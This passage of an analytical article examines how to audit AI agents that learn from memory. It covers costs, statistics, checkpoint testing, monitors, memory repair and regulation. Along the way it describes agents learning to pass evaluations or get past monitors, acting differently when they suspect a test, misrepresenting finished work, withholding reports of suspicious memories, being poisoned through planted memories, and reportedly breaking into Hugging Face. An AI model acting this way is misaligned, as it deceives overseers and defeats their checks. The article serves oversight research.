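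Memory banks would probably be harder to make anonymous than chats. Even if no single entry identifies a person, the whole bank can, because few people share the same employer, illness and travel dates. A developer could replace such details, but an agent's mistakes often depend on them. In an earlier experiment, an assistant mixed up diabetic patients' treatments. Those records would be no use to an auditor if the cleaning software had replaced every patient's details with "a patient".

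Outside auditors usually have no access to private traffic, so OpenAI tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. OpenAI replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5 models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent traffic. When OpenAI used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, it was right 63.9 percent of the time.

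That is better than nothing for an auditor with no other source, but some errors are much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that 95 percent of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's job. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were just a greeting.

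Outside auditors also rarely see a model's reasoning. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error in forecasts of misaligned conduct only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

They also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, and the ranking nearly matched one based on Petri, the tool that invents its scenarios. Of the 55 possible pairs among the 11 models in both rankings, 53 came out in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll consider two explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal general tendencies that carry over to serious situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as making things up. Neither method gave the models months of their own memories, so the agreement is not evidence about agents that have them.

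Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to help build public collections of long, tool-using work that spans many sessions, gathered with users' consent, and to check these collections against private traffic. Auditing learning agents would also require copies of their memory banks, saved at intervals, and volunteers would be sharing much more than a few chats. Until such collections exist, outsiders depend on the developer's own figures, even if the developer publishes its forecasts before a release and the actual rates afterwards.

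## How does the cost of an audit grow when the agent keeps learning?

An agent can behave well with one memory bank and badly with another, so each bank needs its own round of tests, whether the auditor invents the memories or collects them from volunteers. A frozen agent needs only one round. Researchers have published the cost of one round, and it is fairly easy to calculate how learning on the job multiplies it.

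### What one round of tests costs

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) paid an average of $0.83 to $1.53 per Petri conversation of up to 30 turns, depending on the target model. These prices cover the auditor and the target but not the judge. *AuditBench* (2026) reports about 318 Petri conversations for each model, three for each of 106 scenarios, which would cost between $260 and $490 at those prices.

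*Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, estimates that about 1,000 test runs cost between $50 and $500 per agent. The upper figure looks too low, because the paper's own prices and token counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 give a total of $1,050. Even so, a basic audit is cheap for an AI company.

Longer tasks cost more to run. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a software-engineering benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that 242 agent runs, each covering a whole benchmark, cost about $46,000, or $190 per run. In *Video2World* (2026), a test of coding agents, a single task cost about $14 with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 and about $6 with GPT-6 Astra. These benchmarks measure ability, but a behavioural audit with equally long tasks would presumably cost about as much.

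The cost also tends to rise faster than an audit's length, because an agent rereads the growing record of its work every time it acts. *Proof of Time* (2026) reports this effect for an agent whose message limit was raised from 15 to 30 or 50. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, about eight times as many, the cost of auditing Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose about 27-fold, from $0.93 to $24.90.

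Making audits more realistic also raises their cost. In one method the researchers tested, the auditor drafts four versions of each action, revises each version twice using criticism from a copy of the model being audited, and continues with the version that looks most like real use. This raised the cost of auditing Claude Opus 4.8 from $1.44 to $33.80 per conversation. When the researchers showed the model an audit and a real conversation side by side, it picked the audit as more realistic 7 percent of the time, up from 2 percent. Spending a similar amount on longer audits revealed more concerning behaviour but did not make the audits more realistic. A developer that thinks its model is probably not hiding anything may therefore prefer longer audits.

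### The formula

The number of tokens in an audit of a learning agent is

S · M · K · E · T + M · K · G.

S is the number of scenarios, M the number of memory states the auditor tests at each checkpoint, K the number of checkpoints, E the number of times the auditor repeats each scenario, and T the number of tokens per run. G is the number of tokens needed to make one memory state. For a frozen agent, M and K are 1 and G is zero.

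Because the factors in the first term multiply, moderate increases in several of them can make the audit very large. The factors also affect each other, since an agent with more memory may read more of it during each run, which increases T.

G depends on how the auditor makes the memory states. Al-Tawaha and colleagues replayed the agent's history from the beginning for each snapshot. For a history of 4,000 interactions with a snapshot every 200, this means processing 42,000 interactions. An auditor who copies the memory at each stage and then lets the agent continue processes only 4,000, so the second term of the formula shrinks to M times the cost of one full history.

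### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. A developer runs each of 1,000 scenarios once, at 30,000 tokens per run. It then repeats the audit with 20 memory states, each of which adds 200,000 tokens to every run. Finally, it tests 20 states at each of 12 monthly checkpoints. The table uses a price of $5 per million input tokens, which *TraceBench* (2026) gives for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The table leaves out the cost of making the states.

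| Audit | Runs | Tokens | Cost compared with no memory | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1,000 | 30 million | 1 | $150 |
| 20 memory states | 20,000 | 4.6 billion | 153 | $23,000 |
| 20 states at each of 12 checkpoints | 240,000 | 55.2 billion | 1,840 | $276,000 |
| Same, with cached memory | 240,000 | 55.2 billion | 400 | $60,000 |
| Same, retrieving 5,000 tokens of memory per run | 240,000 | 8.4 billion | 280 | $42,000 |

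A research group can afford to use several billion tokens. The experiments in *DecisionBench* (2026), a test of how agents delegate work, used about 5.2 billion tokens and cost only $8,824, partly because many of the models were cheap.

Caching makes the largest difference. When many prompts begin with the same text, a provider can store the processed text and charge less for reading it again. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price on most models. The 200,000 tokens of memory then cost as much as 20,000 ordinary ones, so each run costs the equivalent of 50,000 tokens instead of 230,000. This reduces the factor from 1,840 to 400. These figures leave out the cost of first storing each state, which is 1.25 times the normal price, but for 240 states this adds only about $300.

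Some newer models have larger discounts. Respan, a software vendor, lists cached reads for Claude Opus 5.5 at $0.20 per million tokens, compared with $4 for ordinary input. At that ratio, the factor would be 320.

An agent that retrieves only a few entries from its memory costs even less to audit. With 5,000 tokens of retrieved text per run, the factor falls to 280 even without caching. But Ahlqvist and colleagues write of their own method that "caching changes the constant, not the slope", and neither caching nor retrieval can bring the factor below 240, the number of memory states multiplied by the number of checkpoints.

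These savings depend on careful engineering. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, stored text expires after five minutes by default, although each use renews it. An auditor should therefore run all the scenarios for one memory state close together, and put the memory before any text that varies between runs. Ahlqvist and colleagues stored each prompt together with text that changed every time, so later calls could not reuse much of what was stored. Writing to the cache made up 73 percent of the cost of their more realistic audits of Sonnet 4.6, and they estimate that a correct set-up would have roughly halved the bill. If the same mistake made every run in the example store its memory afresh, the factor would be 2,240, which is higher than without caching.

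When caching works, it can make long prompts cheap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that look for errors in benchmark tasks, typically reading 100,000 to 600,000 cached tokens per task. Checking a benchmark of 500 tasks cost about $200 to $400.

The prices in the table are probably too low for a real behavioural audit, because they count each token once, at the input price, and leave out the auditor model. In practice, models reread their context at every turn, and output tokens cost five or six times as much as input tokens. At the $1.44 that Ahlqvist and colleagues paid per plain audit of Opus 4.8, 240,000 conversations would cost about $350,000 before the agent read any memory. Rereading 200,000 cached tokens of memory at each of 25 turns, at $0.50 per million, would add about $600,000. The same number of the more realistic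 audits would cost $8.1 million, again without memory.

### How many runs are enough?

The example fixed the number of runs in advance, but an auditor should choose it according to how rare a failure the audit has to detect. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misconduct in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the rate after a clean audit:

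p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 clean runs. At Petri's prices, these would cost between $25,000 and $46,000 for a single memory state.

This rule assumes the judge recognises every failure. Finding a kind of misconduct nobody anticipated takes more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit of replayed conversations would detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times. With about 700,000 replies, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, the lowest rate they could reliably detect was about 0.003 percent. That is nearly seven times the simple rule's bound for the same number of clean runs. They also note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

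### Why more runs cannot replace more memory states

Repeated runs from one memory state count as only one sample of the states an agent can reach. Suppose that 1 percent of those states are dangerous. A random sample of m states includes at least one dangerous state with probability 1 − 0.99ᵐ, which reaches 95 percent at m = 299. With 20 states, the probability is only 18 percent, however many scenarios the auditor runs in each. Even if the sample includes a dangerous state, the auditor will learn of it only if one of the scenarios reveals the misconduct.

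A standard formula from survey statistics describes how much information is lost. An auditor picks m states at random and runs k randomly chosen scenarios in each. Let p be the average rate of misconduct. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly misconduct clusters in particular states. It is 0 if every state has the same rate and 1 if the agent always misbehaves in some states and never in others. The variance of the estimated rate is

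Var = [p(1 − p) / mk] · [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The left-hand factor is the variance for mk independent runs, and the right-hand factor is the penalty for grouping them. Suppose the agent misbehaves in half its runs in the dangerous 1 percent of states and never in other states. Then ρ is about 0.5. With 1,000 runs in each of 20 states, the penalty is about 498, so the 20,000 runs give only as much information as about 40 independent runs.

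It would be better to spread the runs over more states, but each new state costs something to make. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

k = √[(cost of making a state / cost of a run) · (1 − ρ) / ρ].

Suppose each state requires a history of 4,000 interactions at 5,000 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, which is equivalent to 400 of the cached runs in the example. With ρ at 0.5, the auditor should then run about 20 scenarios per state. The budget for 20 states with 1,000 runs each would cover 66 states with 20 runs each. Those 1,320 runs would give as much information as about 126 independent runs, and the chance of including a dangerous state would rise from 18 to 48 percent.

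With only 20 scenarios per state, however, the auditor could easily miss a danger that appears in one scenario out of a thousand. No one knows ρ for real deployed agents, either. If ρ is close to zero, an audit with a few memory states and many scenarios would work well. A developer could estimate ρ from a pilot with perhaps 50 states, though the estimate would be poor if the dangerous states were rare enough for the pilot to miss them.

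### Time, reviewers and customers

Some of what an audit requires, such as calendar time, does not appear on the provider's bill. The experiments in *DecisionBench* needed about 59 days of model running time but took 11 days, because the researchers could run many tasks at once. An auditor can also build many histories at once, but has to build each one in order, since what the agent does in March depends on what it stored in February.

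In *Video2World*, a task took an agent about 31 minutes on average. At 20 such tasks on each of 130 working days, building a single six-month history would take about eight weeks of continuous running. Williams and colleagues studied four models that OpenAI released over about eight months, so building the history would take most of the time between releases. The next model might also write different notes, and the auditor would then have to start again.

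The need for human review may limit audits more than money does. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had a person check their automated judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of answers. The judge had attributed a violation to memory in 161 pairs, and the reviewer agreed on only 81 of them. The judge missed no violation that the reviewer attributed to memory. The researchers therefore treat their rates as upper bounds, but argue that the upward trend is real because the judge's errors did not depend on how much memory the agent had.

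If a large audit had a similar error rate, 80 false alarms in 855 pairs would become about 22,000 in 240,000 runs. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person nearly 1,900 hours, or about a year of work. The judge was Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is now several generations old, and a newer model would probably do better. But even if it made a tenth as many errors, checking them would take more than a month. In his essay for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen adds that the staff who could rerun an audit may already be working on the next model.

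The cost also depends on whether users share a memory. A developer that pools all experience into one model has only one state to test at each checkpoint, while a developer that gives each of 50,000 customers an agent with its own memory has 50,000. Running all 1,000 scenarios on each state would cost $12.5 million per checkpoint at the cached price from the example.

Auditing a random sample takes much less work, because the required sample size depends on how common dangerous agents are and hardly at all on the number of customers. If 1 percent of agents are dangerous, a sample of 299 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one, whether there are 50,000 customers or 5 million. If only 0.1 percent are dangerous, the sample has to grow to 2,995 for the same chance. However, the auditor needs access to a fair sample of real memories, and customers with the most sensitive work may be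 the least willing to provide them.

### Where developers can save

Automated auditors such as Petri have already removed much of the labour and made it practical to run thousands of scenarios, but they do not reduce the number of memory states to test or the time it takes to build a history. They also use tokens to do some of the work that people did. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the auditor model accounted for 65 percent of the tokens in an average Petri run, mostly because it kept rereading its own record.

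A cheaper auditor model would reduce the price per token, but Meridian Labs warns that a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits. Its documentation suggests limiting the number of turns or compressing the auditor's context when it grows too long, both of which reduce the tokens per run. For a learning agent, though, an audit with a limit on turns could miss misconduct that appears only late in a task.

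*EarlyEval* also reduces tokens per run. It uses a small statistical model to predict whether an agent will succeed or fail at a task, and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough. This makes sense for a benchmark that only records success, but it is riskier in a behavioural audit, because an agent that is clearly going to complete its task may still misuse a password before it finishes.

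Another option is to run fewer scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* examines how to select a smaller set of tasks for comparing agents, using results from agents that have already taken the full benchmark. An auditor could select scenarios in the same way, but scenarios that distinguish well between frozen agents may not reveal a bad memory. The auditor would need to check the selection on agents with full memory banks, and running fewer scenarios would not reduce the number of states to audit.

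The auditor could address that number directly by choosing memory states adaptively, testing many briefly and then doing most of the testing on the suspicious ones. Williams and colleagues suggest a related method for rare failures in replayed conversations, sampling the riskier cases more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the resulting bias. No published audit appears to have applied either idea to memory states.

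A tool for the first stage may already exist. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that uses what an agent has retrieved from memory to predict whether its answer will contain a violation, before the agent writes anything. It caught 97 percent of violations in their medical practice and 98 percent in their university office, though with many false alarms. They intended it to safeguard deployed agents, but an auditor could use it to screen memory banks without doing full runs.

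Suppose such a screen flagged 5 percent of states and these included every dangerous one. If 1 percent of all states were dangerous, one in five flagged states would be dangerous, and fully testing 14 of them would give a 95 percent chance of including a dangerous one. But to find 14 flagged states, the auditor would have to create about 280 states. The screen therefore reduces the number of full tests but hardly changes the number of histories that someone has to build. It would also have to detect the danger, and a monitor trained to spot leaked records might miss notes that have gradually made an agent careless about permission.

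Auditors can also reuse their probes across states and checkpoints, which saves writing new ones and makes comparisons more precise. A difficult probe affects the results for both states, so much of its effect cancels out when the auditor subtracts one result from the other. Reuse doesn't reduce the number of runs, though, and the probes still cover only the situations their authors thought of.

An auditor could further reduce the number of runs by testing the memoryless copy only once. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' set-up, running 40 probes with and without memory at 20 snapshots takes 1,600 runs for each memory design. The memoryless copy does not change as the history grows, so its answers to the 40 probes could be reused at every snapshot, which would reduce the total to 840. Since a model's answers vary by chance, it would be sensible to use some of the runs saved to repeat those 40,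 because an error in the baseline would affect every later comparison.

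## What do repeated audits of the deployed agent catch, and what do they miss?

Checkpoint audits test an agent with real memories, but only after it has begun to work with them. So they are useful only if they find changes fairly quickly and somebody has time to run them.

### How to audit a checkpoint

The auditor first copies the agent's whole state. For an agent that learns through text, this means its memory bank, files and current instructions, with a record of the model and software it runs on. The copy may contain the customer's real passwords. If the auditor tests whether the copy will send a confidential file to a stranger while its email program is live, the file may really be sent. The auditor therefore has to disconnect the copy from outside systems and simulate its tools, which makes the test less realistic even though the memories are real.

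Next, the auditor switches learning off so that one probe can't affect later ones. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did this by making the memory read-only. An agent that gets an error when it tries to save a note might behave unusually or suspect a test, so it may be better to let the copy write to a temporary layer and delete that layer after each probe.

Repeated audits should reuse some of the probes from the release audit. Suppose the agent failed 20 of 1,000 probes at release and fails 29 of 1,000 now. If the two audits used different probes, a rise this large would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time. If they used the same probes, the auditor can also count how many results changed. Say the agent now fails 12 probes it used to pass and passes three it used to fail. If these changes were due only to chance, each would be equally likely to go either way, and 12 or more of the 15 would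 be for the worse only 1.8 percent of the time.

The auditor also needs new probes, including some based on what the agent has stored. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, an email thread contained a correction to a company's postal code, but the agent replied with the old code from its memory. No release audit could have included this probe, because the old code existed only in that agent's history.

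The auditor then compares the results with those from the release audit and from a copy of the agent without its memory, which helps locate the cause of a failure.

| Release audit | Memoryless copy now | Agent with memory now | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | The memory |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | A change to the model, instructions or tools |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | A fault that was there at release |
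| Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | The memory has corrected a fault |

Because a model's answers to the same probe vary, the auditor should repeat each probe several times before relying on any row of this table. If the developer has replaced the judge model since release, someone also has to rescore the old transcripts with the new judge. Otherwise, a stricter judge could make the agent seem to have got worse. An agent that learns by changing its weights has no separate memory to remove, so the auditor has to use the saved release version as the baseline.

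### Why the agent must not remember the audit

If a model keeps learning while evaluators test it, it also learns from the tests. Fazl Barez warns in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that the model may then learn to pass evaluations without becoming any safer. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a similar problem with monitors, where an agent that sees how a monitor scores its work is in effect training to get past the monitor.

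This can happen even if the agent does not intend to deceive. Suppose it stores an accurate note that requests from unfamiliar contractors have often turned out to be tests. It might then become careful with unfamiliar contractors and stay careless with everyone else. If the next audit also uses unfamiliar contractors, the score will improve while the agent's ordinary work stays just as risky.

Remembering an audit could also damage the customer's agent. Its memory would fill with invented colleagues and invoices, and with harmful requests. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, memories of harmful requests made agents either less safe or too ready to refuse, depending on how they remembered responding.

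Even after the copy is deleted, a transcript can still reach the live agent through a shared folder, a log file or, if the agent's weights keep changing, the training data its developer collects. Al-Tawaha and colleagues traced passwords by giving each one a unique value. An auditor could similarly put a unique string in every probe and later search the live agent's memory and training data for it.

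### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose a developer audits an agent every D days, and each audit has a chance d of detecting a certain kind of misconduct once the agent has developed it. If the agent changes suddenly at a random moment, the next audit is on average D/2 days away. Each audit that misses the change adds another D days, and the expected number of misses is (1 − d)/d. The mean time from the change to its detection is therefore

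D/2 + D(1 − d)/d = D(1/d − 1/2),

plus the time it takes to run the audit and read the results. With an audit every 30 days and an even chance of detection, this comes to 45 days. An agent that handles 20 tasks a day would complete 900 of them in that time. If the audit itself takes two weeks, the delay is nearly two months.

| Time between audits | Mean delay, d = 0.9 | Mean delay, d = 0.5 | Mean delay, d = 0.1 |
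|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4 days | 11 days | 67 days |
| 30 days | 18 days | 45 days | 285 days |
| 90 days | 55 days | 135 days | 855 days |

The formula suits abrupt changes, such as the refund agent's collapse around round 60. When an agent gets worse gradually, early audits are less likely than later ones to detect the change.

Weekly audits look much better in the table, but they cost over four times as much as monthly ones if each is equally thorough. If the developer can only afford 1,000 scenarios a month, the benefit of spreading them out depends on how common the misconduct is. When each scenario has an independent chance p of revealing it, an audit of n scenarios has

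d = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the agent misbehaves in one scenario out of 200, a monthly audit of 1,000 scenarios detects the misbehaviour after about 15 days on average, while a daily audit of 33 detects it after about six. If it misbehaves in one out of 1,500, the delays are about 47 and 45 days. Frequent small audits therefore catch common misconduct sooner, but for rare misconduct the schedule hardly matters, and only running more scenarios will help.

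These figures also assume that each audit has an independent chance of detecting the problem, which is not true when the same probes are repeated. Suppose a fixed set of probes always detects half of the ways an agent can go wrong and never detects the other half. On average, d is 0.5, but with monthly audits the delay is 15 days for the first half and unlimited for the second. Only new probes protect against this, and they help only if the people writing them think of something new to test.

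Some damage is done before an audit can find it. If an agent sends a customer's records to the wrong person in the second week, an audit in the fourth week may explain why, but it can't undo the disclosure. An audit can also give a false sense of safety if the agent changes soon afterwards. The developer would need live safeguards for such cases, including limits on what the agent can do without approval.

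### False alarms

An audit can also report a decline that has not happened. Suppose each one has a 5 percent chance of doing so. If the audits are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year of monthly audits is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46.

A developer that audits 20 unchanged agents every month should expect about 12 false alarms a year. Each one takes staff time to investigate, and if the developer rolls the agent back too hastily, the customer loses useful learning.

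The auditor can set a stricter threshold, but the audit will then miss more real changes. To keep one agent's yearly chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, each audit's false-alarm rate must be about 0.4 percent. The auditor can also run a second audit with new probes and act only if both find a problem. This reduces the combined false-alarm rate to 0.25 percent, or 3 percent over the year. But if each audit has an even chance of detecting a real change, both will detect it a quarter of the time, and the mean delay before detection grows from 45 to 105 days.

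A larger second audit avoids much of that loss and adds little to the average cost, because it runs only after an alarm. While waiting for the second result, the developer could also restrict the agent's permissions, which is easier to undo than deleting its memory.

### Repair or roll back

Once a problem is confirmed, the developer would ideally remove only the memories that caused it. In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a way to find these memories. In their test memory banks, 15 or 20 percent of the records were misleading ones planted by an attacker posing as an ordinary user.

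Their method replays each failure several times, leaving out a different retrieved memory each time. Let h be a score for how harmful an output is, y the original harmful output, and yᵢ the output without memory i. The influence of that memory is

h(y) − h(yᵢ).

A large value means the agent behaves much better without the memory. A second score measures how strongly the memory contradicts similar entries. The method combines the two scores, and the auditor deletes the highest-ranking memories only after the method has analysed every failure, since an early deletion could distort later scores.

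Before the repair, the attack succeeded in 50 to 83 percent of tests, depending on the model and the task. Afterwards it never succeeded in five of the six combinations of model and task, and succeeded in 10 percent of tests in the sixth. Deleting the same number of memories at random made almost no difference. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model, which are all old now, but the method does not depend on a particular model.

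The method would probably work less well on drift that comes from ordinary work. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the influence score is weaker when several memories support the same harmful behaviour, and that the method is limited when planted records become dense. The coding agent with 40 notes about hurried merges is an extreme case. Removing any one note leaves 39 others with the same effect, and because all of them are accurate, none contradicts the rest.

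An agent that learns through its weights has no memory entries to delete. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could give such an agent a little character training each day, before putting it back to work, to keep its values from drifting. Nobody has shown that this would reverse a change that an audit has already found.

The simplest remedy is to go back to an earlier state. Alex Mallen points out in his essay for Redwood Research that a developer can almost always reset an agent to the state in which it was released. To lose less, the developer might restore the last checkpoint that passed its audit. But that checkpoint may have passed only because the audit missed the problem. If each audit has a chance d of detecting it, the checkpoint from j audits ago already contains the problem with probability

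(1 − d)ʲ.

With d at 0.5, the most recent checkpoint that passed is bad half the time. Going back three checkpoints reduces that chance to 12.5 percent but loses about three months of learning if the audits are monthly. The developer should therefore use the probes that revealed the problem to audit the old checkpoints again before restoring one.

### Which copies to audit

When each customer's agent has its own memory, the developer has to choose which agents to audit. A random sample of about 300 will probably reveal a problem that affects 1 percent of agents, as the last section showed, but it does much less to protect any individual customer.

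Suppose a developer has 50,000 customers and audits 300 randomly chosen agents a month, with an even chance of detecting a problem in each. Each month, the developer has a 0.3 percent chance of auditing a particular bad agent and detecting its problem. By the delay formula, finding it would take about 27 years on average. If the problem is common, however, the developer will soon find it in another customer's agent and can search all the other memory banks for the same cause.

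The auditor can find unusual problems sooner by sampling some agents more heavily. Agents with broad permissions are obvious candidates because they can do more damage. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiments also suggest looking at agents with large memories, particularly those that search their whole history or rely on summaries. If the auditor samples these agents ten times as often as the rest, it has to give each one a tenth of the weight when estimating the average rate of misconduct.

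The developer also has to decide whether to audit the same agents every month. Doing so makes it easier to see when a change began and allows the precise comparison of individual probes described above, but agents outside the group could go wrong without anyone noticing. It would probably be sensible to keep some agents in every audit and replace the rest each month.

Auditors will not have access to some agents, such as OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, asks whether individual learning models will stay on AI companies' servers or run on equipment the user controls, and expects the answer to affect how anyone could monitor them.

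Keeping checkpoints also means keeping personal data. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a teaching text on AI systems that process such data, recommends auditing periodically after deployment and being able to return to earlier versions. It adds that under European data protection law, developers may not keep personal data longer than necessary and may have to remove the influence of a person's data from a model if that person asks. A developer that keeps a year of checkpoints would presumably have to do this for all of them, which would change the versions it could later restore.

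### Who has time to run the audits?

Mallen objects that the audit team may be busy with the next model. This is a serious objection even for a rich company, because experienced auditors are harder to add than computing power. A developer can reply that it does not have to run a full audit of every agent on a fixed schedule, and researchers have suggested several signs that an audit is due that take less work to check.

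Mallen suggests searching the agent's memory for bad ideas that may be spreading. A note might be spreading if the agent consults it far more often than others, or if it noticeably changes how the agent acts. The developer could also ask the agent whether its memory contains anything suspicious, but an agent that reads a bad idea and agrees with it may choose not to report it. A copy of the agent without the memory would be less likely to share the idea, but it may not understand enough of the context to recognise a bad action. It also takes more compute to run, because it can't reuse the computation the agent has already done.

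Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor could also trigger audits. It compares the people and details mentioned in a request with those in each retrieved memory, and factors in how old and similar the memories are. When it predicts a violation, the developer can remove the suspect memories, answer without memory, or send the request for verification.

The monitor found nearly all the violations, but only about 54 percent of its alarms were correct in the medical practice and 40 percent in the university office. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from published scores that the researchers averaged over eight memory designs. The monitor still had a better overall balance between catching violations and avoiding false alarms than monitors built on US privacy rules for health and student records.

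The monitor's precision would probably be much worse in ordinary use, where violations are rarer. If a fifth of the answers in the medical test contained a violation, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about a fifth of the safe ones. At that error rate, about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false in an office where only 1 percent of answers contain a violation. A single alarm would therefore be a poor reason to start a full audit, though a sudden rise in one agent's alarms might justify one.

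Barez suggests that if researchers knew which internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after each batch of weight updates. Checking 50 features, his example, would take far less work than testing thousands of prompts. The features might also weaken before the model's behaviour visibly changes. However, current methods mostly describe a fixed model, and researchers lack mature tools for tracking features as a model learns. The check would also have limited use for text memories, which leave the weights unchanged.

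The forecasting monitor that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose could also prompt an audit. To forecast several sessions ahead, the monitor has to predict how the agent will respond and how those responses will affect what users ask next. They want the monitor to report how uncertain its forecasts are and to flag agents that are becoming harder to predict. They consider forecasting especially important against attackers, because it could detect that a series of requests is steering the agent towards dangerous behaviour.

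The monitor relies on similar states leading to similar behaviour, so it would fail on a chaotic agent. It also learns only from what happened in the sandbox. The paper suggests combining it with a reporting system like the one regulators use for medicines, in which doctors and patients report side effects. For an agent, complaints from several customers about the same behaviour could prompt an audit even if no monitor had detected a problem.

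### Releasing snapshots only after an audit

A developer can also release what the agent learns only as fast as auditors can test it. The agent learns in the background while customers use a frozen snapshot. Auditors test a newer snapshot, and customers receive it only if it passes. Between releases, the frozen-system assumption holds again, and customers use only snapshots that auditors have examined.

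Customers would then always use a somewhat outdated agent. If an audit takes three weeks and the team starts the next one immediately afterwards, each snapshot is three weeks old when customers receive it and six weeks old when the next one replaces it. This delay may be acceptable for general skills, but it would be frustrating for personal memory, because a customer who corrected the agent might have to repeat the correction for more than a month.

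The developer could let the agent remember simple facts immediately but hold back new working habits until the next audit. The two would be hard to separate, though. For example, "The finance team approved three payments without an invoice" is a fact, but the agent may treat it as permission to do the same.

Competition would also make long delays unpopular. Wilf-Townsend reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, updates one of its models several times a day. A developer on that schedule would need an audit that takes only a few hours, or would have to release most updates without one. Audited snapshots could also still differ greatly from one another, so each new one would still need a full audit.

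### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets rules for continued learning only in systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring. The provider must assess such a system before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification". Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count, so learning within those limits needs no new assessment. Providers must also reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs, and monitor its performance throughout its life. These duties had not begun to apply by late 2026.

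The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical software. Under its final guidance of December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely risks and benefits. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow software that reads X-rays to retrain on new images if its accuracy on a fixed test stays above an agreed level.

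Both arrangements work best when the provider can say in advance what will change. This is reasonable to expect of software that reads X-rays, which has one job and a clear measure of success. A general office agent may learn thousands of things that nobody planned, so the developer can't list them in advance. The developer could instead specify limits on the agent's learning and a set of probes that every checkpoint must pass. This would be a kind of bounded update, with the bounds defined partly by the agent's behaviour.

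For future rules, Barez suggests that evaluation reports include an estimate of how long their results will remain valid and a description of what would trigger a new evaluation. He also proposes detailed logs of what a model learns, and continuous certification, in which regulators monitor a model's behaviour as it changes.

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, expects regulators may want to examine individual users' copies of a model, or to regulate how developers allow models to change. Examining users' copies could seriously invade their privacy. He also describes how hard it would be to assign blame. In his example, an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches a specialised model to discriminate against clients, although its original developer had taken effective precautions. The user caused the change but may know much less about preventing it than the developer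 or the company that adapted the model for insurers.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to go beyond what the law requires and admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version just before release is too late. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Apollo Research says the problem arose much earlier in development. When agents learn on the job, evaluators also have a reason to stay after release.

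Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR has six people at Anthropic, with desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require cuts in a few categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

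OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. He hopes it is a first step towards the full commitment.

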